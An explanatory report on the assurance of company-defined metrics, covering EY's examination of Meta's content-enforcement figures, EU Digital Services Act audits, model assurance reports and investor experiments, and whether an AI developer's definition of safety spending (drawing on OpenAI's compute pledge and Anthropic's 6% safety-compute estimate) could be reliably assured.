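Meta's report contradicts itself about what EY checked the figures against. Meta's management asserts that it prepared the metrics using "the specified metrics criteria included as an appendix to this report". The only appendix, Appendix A, describes the metrics and how Meta calculates them. But EY describes Appendix A as additional information that is not part of management's assertion. EY did not apply its procedures to the appendix and gives no opinion on it.

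EY instead refers to "the criteria specified within the management's assertion". The assertion contains a table that briefly describes each metric, and these descriptions may be the criteria. That would fit EY's wording but contradict Meta's reference to an appendix.

The short descriptions also leave out rules that anyone would need to repeat the calculation. For instance, the table describes "content actioned" as a number of "pieces of content", but the definition of a piece is in Appendix A. If Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces, one for the post and one for each photo, but it counts a similar Instagram post as one piece. Two practitioners who had only the table could reach very different totals, so it would be hard to call these criteria reliable.

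Appendix A also explains how Meta decides which violations it found "proactively". If a user reports a whole Facebook page and Meta then finds a violating post on it, Meta normally counts the post as its own discovery, unless someone also reported that particular post. Counting these posts raises the proactive rate, and readers could not infer the rule from the table.

EY may have used the detailed rules as criteria while declining to give an opinion on the text of the appendix. It may also have used fuller definitions from elsewhere, since Appendix A is presented as a summary of a description on Meta's website, and Meta presumably had internal documents too. The contradiction could also be a drafting mistake. The word "Criteria" adds to the confusion, because EY defines it as the COSO framework, while Meta uses it for both the framework and the rules for the metrics.

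A reader can conclude that EY found no material error in Meta's calculations under some set of criteria. If EY recalculated the counts, those criteria must have been more detailed than the table, but the reader can't tell which document contained them. The reader also can't assume that EY verified Appendix A, including its statement that at least two people review each sampled view.

American standards required EY to consider whether the criteria were suitable, but a practitioner need not publish that assessment, so the lack of a published one doesn't mean EY never made it. Meta and EY could have prevented the confusion by identifying the criteria by title, version and date, as Barclays did with version 4.1 of its framework.

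### Were these the right metrics?

Three years earlier, Meta, then called Facebook, had asked a group of academics a different question. Two Yale professors chaired the seven-member Data Transparency Advisory Group. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they wrote their report so that the payment could not depend on their findings, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019).

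The group considered whether the published metrics were the most informative and what else the public needed to know. Plumb, writing for Facebook in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reported that the group found prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate to be reasonable measures. The group compared prevalence to official crime statistics and recommended additional metrics. Facebook then began publishing the numbers of appeals and restored posts, two of the five metrics that EY later examined.

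Prevalence counts views, and the group's 15 recommendations included also reporting violating posts as a share of all posts. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 posts get 100,000 views in total, and the 10 posts that break the rules get only 20 of those views. Violating content is then 0.02% of views but 1% of posts. A practitioner could confirm either figure, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to know what users see, and the second to someone who wants to know what users write.

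Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains why the company did not adopt the second measure. Facebook's samples favour content that people are likely to see, and a few posts attract most of the views, so an estimate based on posts would be very uncertain. The measure would have required a new system for sampling and labelling, and Facebook decided that other improvements mattered more.

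The group also wanted prevalence to reflect how serious violations are, because otherwise a view of a death threat counts the same as a view of a much milder threat. Facebook agreed that this was worth studying but warned that severity would be hard to measure consistently across kinds of violation and countries.

The group's first recommendation was to publish accuracy rates for enforcement. Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about some content, so there may be no correct label to compare a reviewer's decision with. This makes accuracy harder to report, but Facebook could still give a range. If reviewers labelled 88 of 90 clear cases correctly and another 10 cases were ambiguous, accuracy would be between 88% and 98%, depending on how many of the ambiguous decisions were counted as correct.

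Facebook rejected a suggestion to compare reviewers' decisions with users' own interpretations of the rules, arguing that users often don't know or understand the Community Standards. If so, many readers of a "hate speech" figure will also understand the term differently from Facebook.

The Advisory Group did not audit Facebook's labelling or underlying data. It had confidential descriptions of the process, more detailed breakdowns of the figures and access to the engineers, but no access to user data. It found that Facebook's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described". EY's examination three years later could have tested whether Facebook ran the system as described, but the scope excluded labelling. The group assessed the choice of metrics and EY assessed the calculation, but neither independently checked whether reviewers labelled the posts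 correctly.

### Did Meta repeat the exercise?

Meta does not appear to have published a second assessment of this kind. The timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) shows the stages of one EY assessment. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists no later one, but it mostly covers legally required reports, so a voluntary assessment might not appear there. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* cites the 2019 Advisory Group when it discusses outside input on Meta's methods.

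Meta still publishes enforcement data, now in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but EY's 2022 opinion on the metrics covers only the last three months of 2021. Meta changes its methods and policies from time to time and reflects the effects in the period when it makes the change, so an investor or researcher can't use EY's opinion to judge a figure from 2026.

Meta has since had other audits because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. Meta (2024) reported that more than 90% of the conclusions in an audit published that November showed full compliance. These audits test whether Facebook and Instagram comply with the Act in the European Union. They don't repeat EY's examination of Meta's worldwide enforcement figures.

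### When the law leaves a term undefined

The Digital Services Act audits are still useful for comparison, because the law does not precisely define many of its terms. A platform has to decide what those terms mean before anyone can audit its compliance, which gives it much the same power over the result as a company that writes its own metric.

EY says that in the Google Play audit, it tested compliance against Google's interpretation if it considered that interpretation reasonable, and sometimes recommended improvements. If it considered the interpretation insufficient, it concluded either that Google had not met the obligation or that there were not enough criteria to decide. As in other assurance engagements, EY could not supply a better definition itself.

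For example, the law requires a platform to give users a contact point through which they can communicate "directly and rapidly". Under Google's interpretation, users can communicate rapidly if the required steps "do not hinder submitting the communication". EY tried the available contact options from an EU internet address and examined a sample of messages to check that Google did not rely only on automated replies. It concluded that Google complied.

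Under this interpretation, someone who takes a minute to send a message and waits three weeks for an answer has communicated rapidly. Google could argue that the law concerns how easily users can make contact, while a user might also expect a quick reply. The audit report at least lets readers see the disagreement, because EY prints Google's interpretation next to its own conclusion. Meta's 2022 document would have been much clearer if EY had done the same for each metric.

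An interpretation can also take a subject out of the audit. The law has special rules for platforms where consumers buy from traders. Google considered these rules inapplicable to Google Play, because another Google company was the only trader there. EY listed the rules as not applicable and did not test compliance with them.

Each platform makes its own interpretations, so a positive opinion may rest on a looser standard for one platform than for another. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the audits of 23 services and found that 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive and another 15% were positive with comments. The rules on assessing and reducing risks to society drew some of the most comments, which KPMG attributed partly to their broad and subjective interpretation. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion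 because of the number of European Commission investigations under way. Platforms have since published the 2026 audits, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

Even when the law requires an audit, the platform chooses the auditor. FTI Consulting gave the social network X relatively critical opinions, including on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). In the 2025 audits that KPMG compared, X had no negative opinions on individual obligations, although its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. X may have fixed some of the problems, or BDO may have been more willing to accept its interpretations.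 To find out, a reader would have to compare the two firms' criteria and evidence for each obligation.

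## What the assurance report says and what readers take from it

Few readers will compare two firms' evidence. Most will see only the assurance report, which is a few pages of largely standard wording.

In November 2025, IAASB staff published eight model reports in *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports*. One gives limited assurance on selected disclosures by an imaginary company, ABC, which makes it the closest of the eight to an engagement on a company's own metric. ABC's criteria come from a national law and national standards. None of the eight reports uses criteria that the company wrote itself, so a practitioner who assures a self-defined metric has to adapt the wording.

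### ABC's report, clause by clause

The assurance report opens with the conclusion, where the practitioner names ABC, the year and the pages, and lists the five disclosures covered: a section on governance, a section on risk management and three greenhouse gas figures. Everything else in ABC's sustainability report is "other information", which the practitioner reads for inconsistencies and obvious errors but does not assure. A reader who cares about one number should therefore check first whether it is on the list.

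The practitioner then identifies the criteria. If the company wrote them, the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) also requires the practitioner to state where to find them. EY's report on Meta shows how much confusion an unclear reference can cause.

The practitioner then gives the basis for the conclusion, naming the assurance standard, ethics code and quality rules they followed. Because this is a limited assurance engagement, they must also state that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than it would have been in a reasonable assurance engagement.

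The practitioner warns in a separate paragraph that nobody assured ABC's figures for the previous year. Readers can easily miss the importance of this. If the manufacturer from the green electricity example reports that its green share rose from 60% to 75%, and the practitioner covered only the 75%, nobody has checked the 15-point rise. The practitioner must include a similar paragraph if another firm assured the earlier figure, or if the earlier work had a different scope or level of assurance.

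The section on inherent limitations describes uncertainty that no amount of care would remove. ABC's emissions figures, for example, depend on incomplete science. ABC did not disclose this, and the law did not require it to, but the practitioner explains it in the report because they consider it fundamental to understanding the figures. The required heading refers to limitations "in preparing" the information because the difficulty lies in ABC's measurement, not in the practitioner's checking. Roughness that results only from the company's use of poor data is not an inherent limitation and may be a misstatement.

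The practitioner also sets out who was responsible for what. ABC's managers prepared the figures and ran the controls. The practitioner looked for material misstatements, and warns that fraud is harder to detect than error because people may forge documents or collude to hide it. The practitioner studied ABC's controls to plan the work but gives no conclusion on them, whereas EY gave a separate opinion on Meta's. The standard doesn't require the report to state the size of error the practitioner would have treated as material, so a reader usually can't tell whether "in all material respects" allowed for an error of 1% or 5%.

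The last part is a summary of the work, which the standard requires only for limited assurance. The IAASB's staff left this part of the model report almost blank, partly because they feared that firms would copy any wording they supplied. The practitioner has to describe the procedures in enough detail for readers to understand how much assurance they are getting. For the manufacturer, "we recalculated the percentage" would describe a much weaker check than "we recalculated the percentage and compared twelve months of meter readings with the suppliers' bills".

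### The two forms side by side

If the manufacturer's practitioner adapted the models to its 75% figure, the main differences would be:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Limited Assurance Conclusion | Reasonable Assurance Opinion |
| Conclusion | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 75% is not prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the Basis of Preparation | In our opinion, the 75% is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the Basis of Preparation |
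| Warning that the practitioner did less work | Required | None |
| Summary of the work | Required | Not required |
| How the practitioner assesses risk | For the figure as a whole | For each way the figure could be wrong, such as a missing site |

A limited assurance conclusion is worded as a double negative, and its value depends on how hard the practitioner looked for problems, so the summary of the work matters. When a practitioner gives both levels of assurance in one report, only the limited part includes a list of procedures, and readers could easily think that part was more thorough. The IAASB suggests that practitioners explain the reason for the difference.

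### "Prepared" and "fairly presented"

The practitioner concludes that ABC's disclosures are "prepared" in accordance with the criteria. In other models, the practitioner concludes that the information is "fairly presented", which is a broader claim.

The broader wording applies when the criteria require fair presentation. The international sustainability disclosure standards, for example, require a company to add information if following the specific rules is not enough for investors to understand how sustainability risks and opportunities affect it. The practitioner must then consider the overall presentation, structure and content. Criteria without such a requirement are called compliance criteria, and the practitioner concludes only on whether the company followed them.

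Suppose the manufacturer's rules count wind and nuclear power at its main plant, and the company labels its 75% figure "main plant only". The figure is prepared in accordance with those rules. Under fair presentation criteria, the practitioner would also have to consider whether readers need to know that the second plant runs on coal, even if no specific rule mentions it.

A company-defined metric would probably get the narrower wording in most cases, since a definition of one number rarely includes a general duty to tell readers whatever else they need. Even with that wording, if the practitioner concludes that information is misleading although it follows the criteria, the IAASB requires them to discuss it with management and then decide whether and how to tell readers.

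The wording of American reports can confuse readers. EY's conclusion that Meta's assertion was "fairly stated" is closer to "prepared in accordance with" than to a judgement that the metrics gave a fair picture of what people see on Facebook.

### The special-purpose warning

Sometimes a company prepares a figure for one use. A bank might agree to cut the interest on the manufacturer's loan if the manufacturer's green share reaches 70%, and count nuclear power as green because the bank cares only about carbon emissions. The resulting figure of 75%, which includes nuclear power, suits the loan but would be little use to a fund that avoids nuclear power.

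If the criteria serve a specific purpose like this, the practitioner must alert readers to this and warn that the information may not suit other purposes. The warning goes in an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something important without changing the conclusion. KPMG gave Barclays' readers a similar warning. The AUASB adds that the practitioner may restrict who can receive or use the report, for example to the lenders who asked for it.

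Whether the rule applies depends on what the criteria are for, not who wrote them. If the manufacturer writes a definition for the general public, the practitioner may have no reason to include the warning, even though many readers would have chosen a different definition.

### What a clean conclusion implies about the definition

A practitioner who follows ISSA 5000 must have judged the company's criteria suitable, but the report does not have to include that conclusion. Readers have to infer from the practitioner's reference to the standard that the practitioner found the definition good enough for this engagement and its intended users.

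Readers can't infer from a clean conclusion that the company's definition is the best one, or that any other company uses it. Suppose two manufacturers have identical pairs of factories. One counts nuclear power as green and reports a green share of 45%, and the other counts only wind and reports 30%. If each has a suitable definition and applies it correctly, both can receive clean conclusions with the same wording. The figures differ only because the definitions do, so an investor can't use them to tell which company is greener.

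The conclusion also doesn't mean that 45% is a good result. A company with a terrible safety record could receive a clean reasonable assurance opinion if it had counted its accidents properly.

The CFA Institute (2024), a professional body for investment analysts, advises investors to examine the criteria for themselves. In its example, the assurance statements on Coca-Cola's 2022 sustainability report, the criteria included the company's own manuals, which the practitioners listed in appendices. The institute encourages investors to read those appendices and decide whether the criteria seem reasonable for the business.

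### What readers infer

An experiment with self-defined financial measures suggests that readers may leave that judgement to the auditor. Anderson, Hobson and Sommerfeldt (2021), in *Auditing Non-GAAP Measures*, asked participants to make investment judgements about a company that reported such a measure. Some participants saw a measure informative enough to use, and others saw one they should have disregarded. In each case, the measure was either audited or unaudited.

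| | Unaudited | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that investors should use | Participants used it | Participants used it |
| Measure that investors should not use | Participants did not use it | Participants used it |

Participants who saw the weak measure without an audit could evidently tell that it was weak. Those who saw it with an audit relied on it anyway. They apparently took the audit as a sign that the measure was useful, although it was meant to check only the calculation.

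The experiment tested whether a measure was useful, not whether the company had calculated it correctly, so it could not show the main benefit of an audit, which is catching wrong numbers. It also used financial measures, and readers may treat a count of deleted posts differently. But it is directly relevant to IFRS 18, under which an auditor can't reject a measure for being uninformative.

Research on sustainability reports has mostly examined the level of assurance. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its water-reduction target. Half saw a limited assurance report and half a reasonable assurance report. They rated, on 11-point scales, how confident they were that the water disclosure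 was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

The students were less confident under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, but under limited assurance they were still significantly more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040). Under reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly. The students seem to have underestimated how much less work limited assurance involves.

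This evidence is only suggestive. The test of whether the gap was larger under limited assurance gave p = 0.042, but it was one-tailed, meaning that it counted only a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The auditors' confidence is also an imperfect benchmark, since auditors may themselves be too cautious or too confident. The company followed recognised reporting standards, so the experiment did not test how people react to a definition a company has written to suit itself.

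Real readers may do worse than these students, who had help that few people who download a sustainability report get. Bhaskar and colleagues asked participants questions about the assurance report, corrected their wrong answers, and did not let them continue until they had answered correctly.

*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) reports an experiment in Egypt that began with 87 responses from students on master's and doctoral business courses. Although the materials explained the levels of assurance, 39 of the respondents (45%) did not correctly identify the level they had seen, and the researchers excluded them.

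The remaining 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance than to limited assurance, and it made no significant difference whether an audit firm or another kind of firm had done the work. These results cover only people who had understood the report. Everyone saw the limited version first, so some of the improvement may have come from the order. The 45% is probably more useful than these results to a company deciding how to present an assured figure.

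Professional readers also respond to assurance. Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, gave Turkish financial analysts a fictional company's report on its efforts against bribery and corruption, and analysed 116 responses. Some analysts saw the report without assurance, and others with limited or reasonable assurance from either the company's financial auditor or another audit firm. The researchers asked how far the analysts relied on the report, how they assessed the company's credit risk, and whether they would recommend or buy its shares.

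Assurance made the analysts' judgements more favourable to the company, and reasonable assurance had a larger effect than limited assurance. The type of firm again made no significant difference. The analysts may have been right to react this way, because a practitioner's assurance gives people more reason to believe a company's good results. But the experiment didn't include a version with a flattering definition, so it can't show whether analysts would have noticed one.

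### Does assurance improve the data?

People could trust assured figures more without the figures being any better. Assurance could plausibly improve the figures, because practitioners ask management to correct the errors they find, ideally before publication. Readers rarely learn of these corrections, and a clean conclusion looks the same whether the practitioner found ten errors that the company corrected or found none.

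Studies of real companies give mixed results. Several in Quick and Yalçin's review link assurance to better sustainability disclosures, cheaper capital and more accurate analyst forecasts. Others found no significant effect on a company's reputation for sustainability or its market value, and one found signs that companies with assured reports were worth less. By contrast, almost all the experiments in the review found that assurance helped the company, for example by making its report more credible or investors more willing to buy its shares.

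In the studies of real companies, the assured data might have been better even without assurance. Where assurance is voluntary, a company with good records has less to fear from a practitioner and may be more likely to hire one. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees which report, but an experiment with an imaginary company can't show whether assurance improves real data. The evidence that assurance makes figures more credible is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

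### Unearned authority

Critics can argue that assuring self-defined metrics gives unearned authority to a self-serving definition. The manufacturer chooses the rules that produce 75% and pays a well-known firm to confirm the calculation. It can then advertise an "independently assured" green share to readers, few of whom will ask who decided to count nuclear power as green.

Supporters can reply that the manufacturer would probably have published the 75% anyway. Without a practitioner, it might have miscalculated the figure or left the definition unpublished. The DXC and Wells Fargo cases show that outsiders can't detect some errors even with a detailed definition. On this view, a checked figure with a published definition is better than an unchecked one, even if the definition is generous.

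The evidence favours the critics when readers see only the headline figure and the news that it has been assured, at least if the definition is poor. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people disregarded a weak measure until an audit gave it credibility. Limited assurance, by far the most common level for sustainability reports, may make this worse, since the students in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues had more confidence in it than auditors did. The criticism is much weaker when the definition is good. People used the informative measure whether or not it was audited, and an audit could also have caught errors in it.

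The supporters have the better argument when readers consult the basis of preparation, as a lender negotiating a loan or a researcher comparing companies would. These readers can decide whether the definition measures what they care about, but they need someone else to check that the company applied it correctly because they can't inspect meter readings or invoices.

This second judgement is based more on reasoning than on experiments. Quick and Yalçin found that professional analysts pay attention to the level of assurance, but this doesn't show that they read definitions critically. An analyst who skips the basis of preparation is in much the same position as any other reader of the headline, and may have more money to invest based on it.

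## Whether an AI developer's definition of safety spending could pass

An AI developer that wanted assurance on its safety spending would have to write the definition itself. Developers have published very little about what they spend on safety. The two most useful examples are OpenAI's 2023 pledge and a measurement Anthropic published in September 2026, and both concern computing power rather than money.

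### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The words "to date" fixed the base of OpenAI's pledge in July 2023, though a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of the company's computing power as it grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by then. The pledge would come to 20 million chip-hours in total, or 5 million a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 500 million chip-hours a year by the fourth year, safety work would get 1% of them.

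OpenAI published neither the base nor a schedule. It also did not say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how it would count safety work by other teams.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

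These accounts suggest that OpenAI gave the work less priority than the pledge implied. But an outsider could not have proved a breach, because the pledge had more than three years left to run and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much was due by that point. A practitioner would have had the same difficulty, even with full access to OpenAI's records.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out three kinds of measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how a developer divides its computing power. The company estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

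Anthropic described the 6% as conservative. The figure left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the separate computing power that runs its safety classifiers, which check for dangerous requests. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't show the company's total effort. A developer could have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and meet all their computing needs with 2% of its chips.

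A basis of preparation should disclose limits like these. But Anthropic calls the metrics prototypes, and IT之家 reports that the company thinks common methods and independent verification are needed before anyone compares laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other large developers do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown.

Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor metrics such as these, which could be a serious check, perhaps more thorough than many limited assurance engagements. It would not be an assurance engagement unless the evaluators also judged whether the criteria were suitable and gave a written conclusion at a stated level of assurance.

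### What the prospectus measures

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that it had filed a prospectus with the SEC for an initial public offering. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so a developer has good reason to word it carefully. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, but puts no amount on that commitment.

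Anthropic does define several measures of its business, including "compute efficiency", the ratio of revenue to the cost of computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, for a ratio of 2.08. The ratio would rise if Anthropic raised its prices, even if its engineers used their chips no better, so the name might mislead readers about what it measures.

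Tully also reports adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an official operating loss of $693 million for the same period, so the adjustments add about $2.3 billion. Other measures include "Run-Rate Revenue" and "Net Revenue Retention". The latter is usually what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what it spent a year earlier, and Anthropic puts its own figure at about 900%.

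None of these measures isolates safety work, and neither would the official figure for research and development. American accounting rules require a company to disclose the total but not to divide it by purpose. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a new rule will require public companies to break down their expenses in more detail, but by type of cost, such as employee pay or depreciation. The salary of a researcher who tests a model for deception would still fall into the same category as that of one who improves the model's coding.

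Anthropic discusses safety among the risks to its business. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Rijo found a warning that the company "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its own safety policy, which could trigger extra safety rules. Investors can learn from this that safety could constrain the business, but they can't learn how much safety costs.

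### What the law requires

New state laws also require large developers to publish safety information, but they do not appear to require a spending figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and incident reports from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could examine a developer's safety procedures thoroughly without calculating their cost.

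The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the subject. Developers that sign it commit to giving the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but they don't have to publish the amounts.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A safety spending figure that a developer chose to publish could fall under that rule, but it would be hard to prove false if the developer had never said what it meant by safety.

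In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) go further and propose that developers publish how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. They suggest starting with the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or having regulators require them directly, so that misreporting carries a real penalty.

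### Who would use the figure

A developer's first draft might define safety spending as "the costs of teams and computing whose primary purpose is to reduce risks from our models". Whether the resulting figure is relevant depends on who needs it and for what.

One possible user is a regulator. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developers devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. A regulator enforcing such a minimum would need to know the share, so a dollar total for safety would be little help without a comparable total for everything else.

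The regulator might also need to know where the extra computing power came from. In Gan's economic model, a developer can take it from customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to learn. The developer could report the same increase in safety computing in both cases.

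An investor deciding whether to buy shares may instead use the figure to see how much safety work adds to costs and whether that amount is growing faster than revenue. A dollar total suits this purpose better than a count of chip-hours.

Members of the public may mainly want to know whether the models are safe, which they can't learn from a spending figure. A developer could spend $1 billion on methods that don't work, while a competitor solved the same problem for $50 million. But voters and prospective employees may also want to know whether a developer has kept a promise about resources, and they need a spending figure to check. If the developer also published the matching total, the draft could therefore produce relevant information for testing a pledge or a legal minimum, though not for comparing the safety of two models.

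### What the draft leaves out

The draft is incomplete. It covers "teams and computing", which probably excludes grants to outside researchers, payments to independent testers and the cost of securing a model against theft. It also doesn't specify whether a manager who spends half her time on safety belongs to a safety team, or whether subsidiaries and contractors count.

The words "primary purpose" also mean that a project's spending counts either in full or not at all. A $100 million project would count in full if it were 55% about safety, by whatever measure the company used, but not at all if it were 45%. Barclays can apply its 90% threshold to amounts such as a client's revenue, but there is no similar amount that shows how much of a project's purpose is safety.

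Some costs of safety never appear as spending. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months to fix a dangerous flaw, the lost sales could exceed the annual budget of its safety team. The definition can't sensibly include lost sales, because nobody knows what they would have been, but the developer could describe such delays alongside the figure.

A looser definition could include items that many readers would not expect. Rijo reports that Anthropic's third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme. If part of such a programme supported charities that work on AI safety, a developer might want to count that part as safety spending. Some readers would accept this, but the donations would not pay for research on the developer's own models. A complete definition would exclude donations or show them separately.

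The developer could close most of these gaps by listing what it counts and what it leaves out. Work that serves two purposes is harder to deal with, because the amounts spent on it are large and any rule for counting them will be disputed.

### Would two practitioners sort a project the same way?

Reliability is the draft's weakest point. Two practitioners could read the same project files, apply the words "primary purpose" honestly and disagree.

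| Project | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that show how a model reaches an answer | They can reveal deception | Engineers use them to improve performance |
| Tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The results show which safeguards it needs | The results help to sell it to security companies |
| Filters that block requests for help with weapons | They prevent misuse | The company could not release its product without them |
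| Software that monitors AI agents | It stops harmful actions | It also catches ordinary mistakes that annoy customers |

Disagreements over what counts as safety work matter most when the projects are expensive. Suppose a developer has 200 small projects that everyone accepts as safety work, costing a total of $100 million, and one $300 million training run that makes a model both more honest and more useful. The developer's safety spending is either $100 million or $400 million, depending on whether the training run counts, and careful accounting for the small projects won't narrow that gap.

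Dean and Larsen apply a stricter rule to mixed work, treating computing as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This removes the need to decide which purpose comes first, but someone still has to predict whether a project will improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen also accept that a crisp definition is hard to write.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set the more modest goal of a definition that reasonable experts would largely apply the same way, even if they can't agree on how much an activity actually advances capabilities. This is close to what accountants mean by reliable criteria. Westover and Sheffield also consider it much worse for the definition to miss capability work than to include some harmless work, and they don't worry much about activities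 that use little computing power.

A developer could test its definition by asking two groups to classify the same projects independently. The test should use projects whose classification is doubtful. If about 94% of the developer's research computing is not dedicated to safety, the groups could agree on how to classify almost all of the computing while disagreeing about every doubtful project.

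The amount of computing power is easier to check than its purpose. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a developer would log who ran each research job, on which chips, when, and with what code and data. A practitioner could compare the total with the number of chips the company had available and look for missing jobs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is a good argument for reporting chip-hours, but a log entry can record the chips accurately and still mislabel the job's purpose.

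Even a good system might be too imprecise to measure a small category. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. In one of their hypothetical disclosures, 64% of computing power goes to capability research and 4% to research that has little effect on capabilities. If the error is 6% of all computing power, the share for capability research could be from 58% to 70%, which is still useful to a regulator trying to slow development, but the share for the other research could be from zero to 10%.

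Another problem with dollar figures is that chip prices vary by contract. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. Suppose a developer pays $2 per chip-hour under one contract and $4 under another, and its safety teams use 10 million chip-hours. Their computing costs $20 million or $40 million, depending on which contract the accountants assign them. A rule that charges every team the same average price would fix this.

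### Which way the company's interest pulls

A developer has a reason to report a large figure to the public and to legislators, because it makes the developer look responsible and may weaken the case for regulation. A broad definition of safety spending produces a larger figure. The incentive to define it broadly would be stronger if the law set a minimum share for safety, since a developer just below the minimum could comply by relabeling a few projects as safety work.

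In a document for investors, a developer may instead have reason to understate its safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, argues that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound more like a normal business. If he is right, the same developer might favour a broad definition on its research page and a narrow one in its prospectus. A practitioner can't assume that bias always makes the figure too high.

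Anthropic's 6% is some evidence that a developer won't necessarily choose the most flattering definition, since counting mixed research and classifiers would have raised the share. But a cautious first figure also makes it easier to show improvement later. If Anthropic then included mixed work without restating the earlier figure, its share would appear to rise even if its use of chips hadn't changed.

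The period also matters, because a share measured over about a week depends heavily on what else was running. If a developer's safety teams use the same number of chips every week, their share will fall during a large training run and rise when the run ends. A company that picks its week after seeing the results could report whichever share it prefers. It can avoid suspicion of doing so by fixing the dates in advance or reporting the whole year.

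Dean and Larsen also warn that people can distort a measure without meaning to deceive anyone. They particularly worry about capability work that a company puts in the wrong category and computing power that falls outside the company's own count. For example, a developer whose safety share had become a target might find good commercial reasons to move some capability research to a partner, which would shrink its total and raise the safety share.

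The draft has no rule on mixed work, the period or changes to the definition, so a practitioner would have good reason to find that it is not neutral. All three rules are easy to write, but the developer would still decide what to put in them.

### How readers understand "safety"

A lay reader could misunderstand "safety spending" in several ways. Some will think it covers protecting children from harmful content, and others that it means preventing AI systems from escaping human control. A few may take a large figure as evidence that the product is safe. The draft's phrase "risks from our models" doesn't make the meaning clear, because a model can also create legal and commercial risks for the company that sells it.

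Even specialised news sites can read the same published figure differently. Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, alongside its 6%. IT之家 describes the 12% as safety's share of the computing power used for AI research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all AI research computing power used for research that AI carries out.

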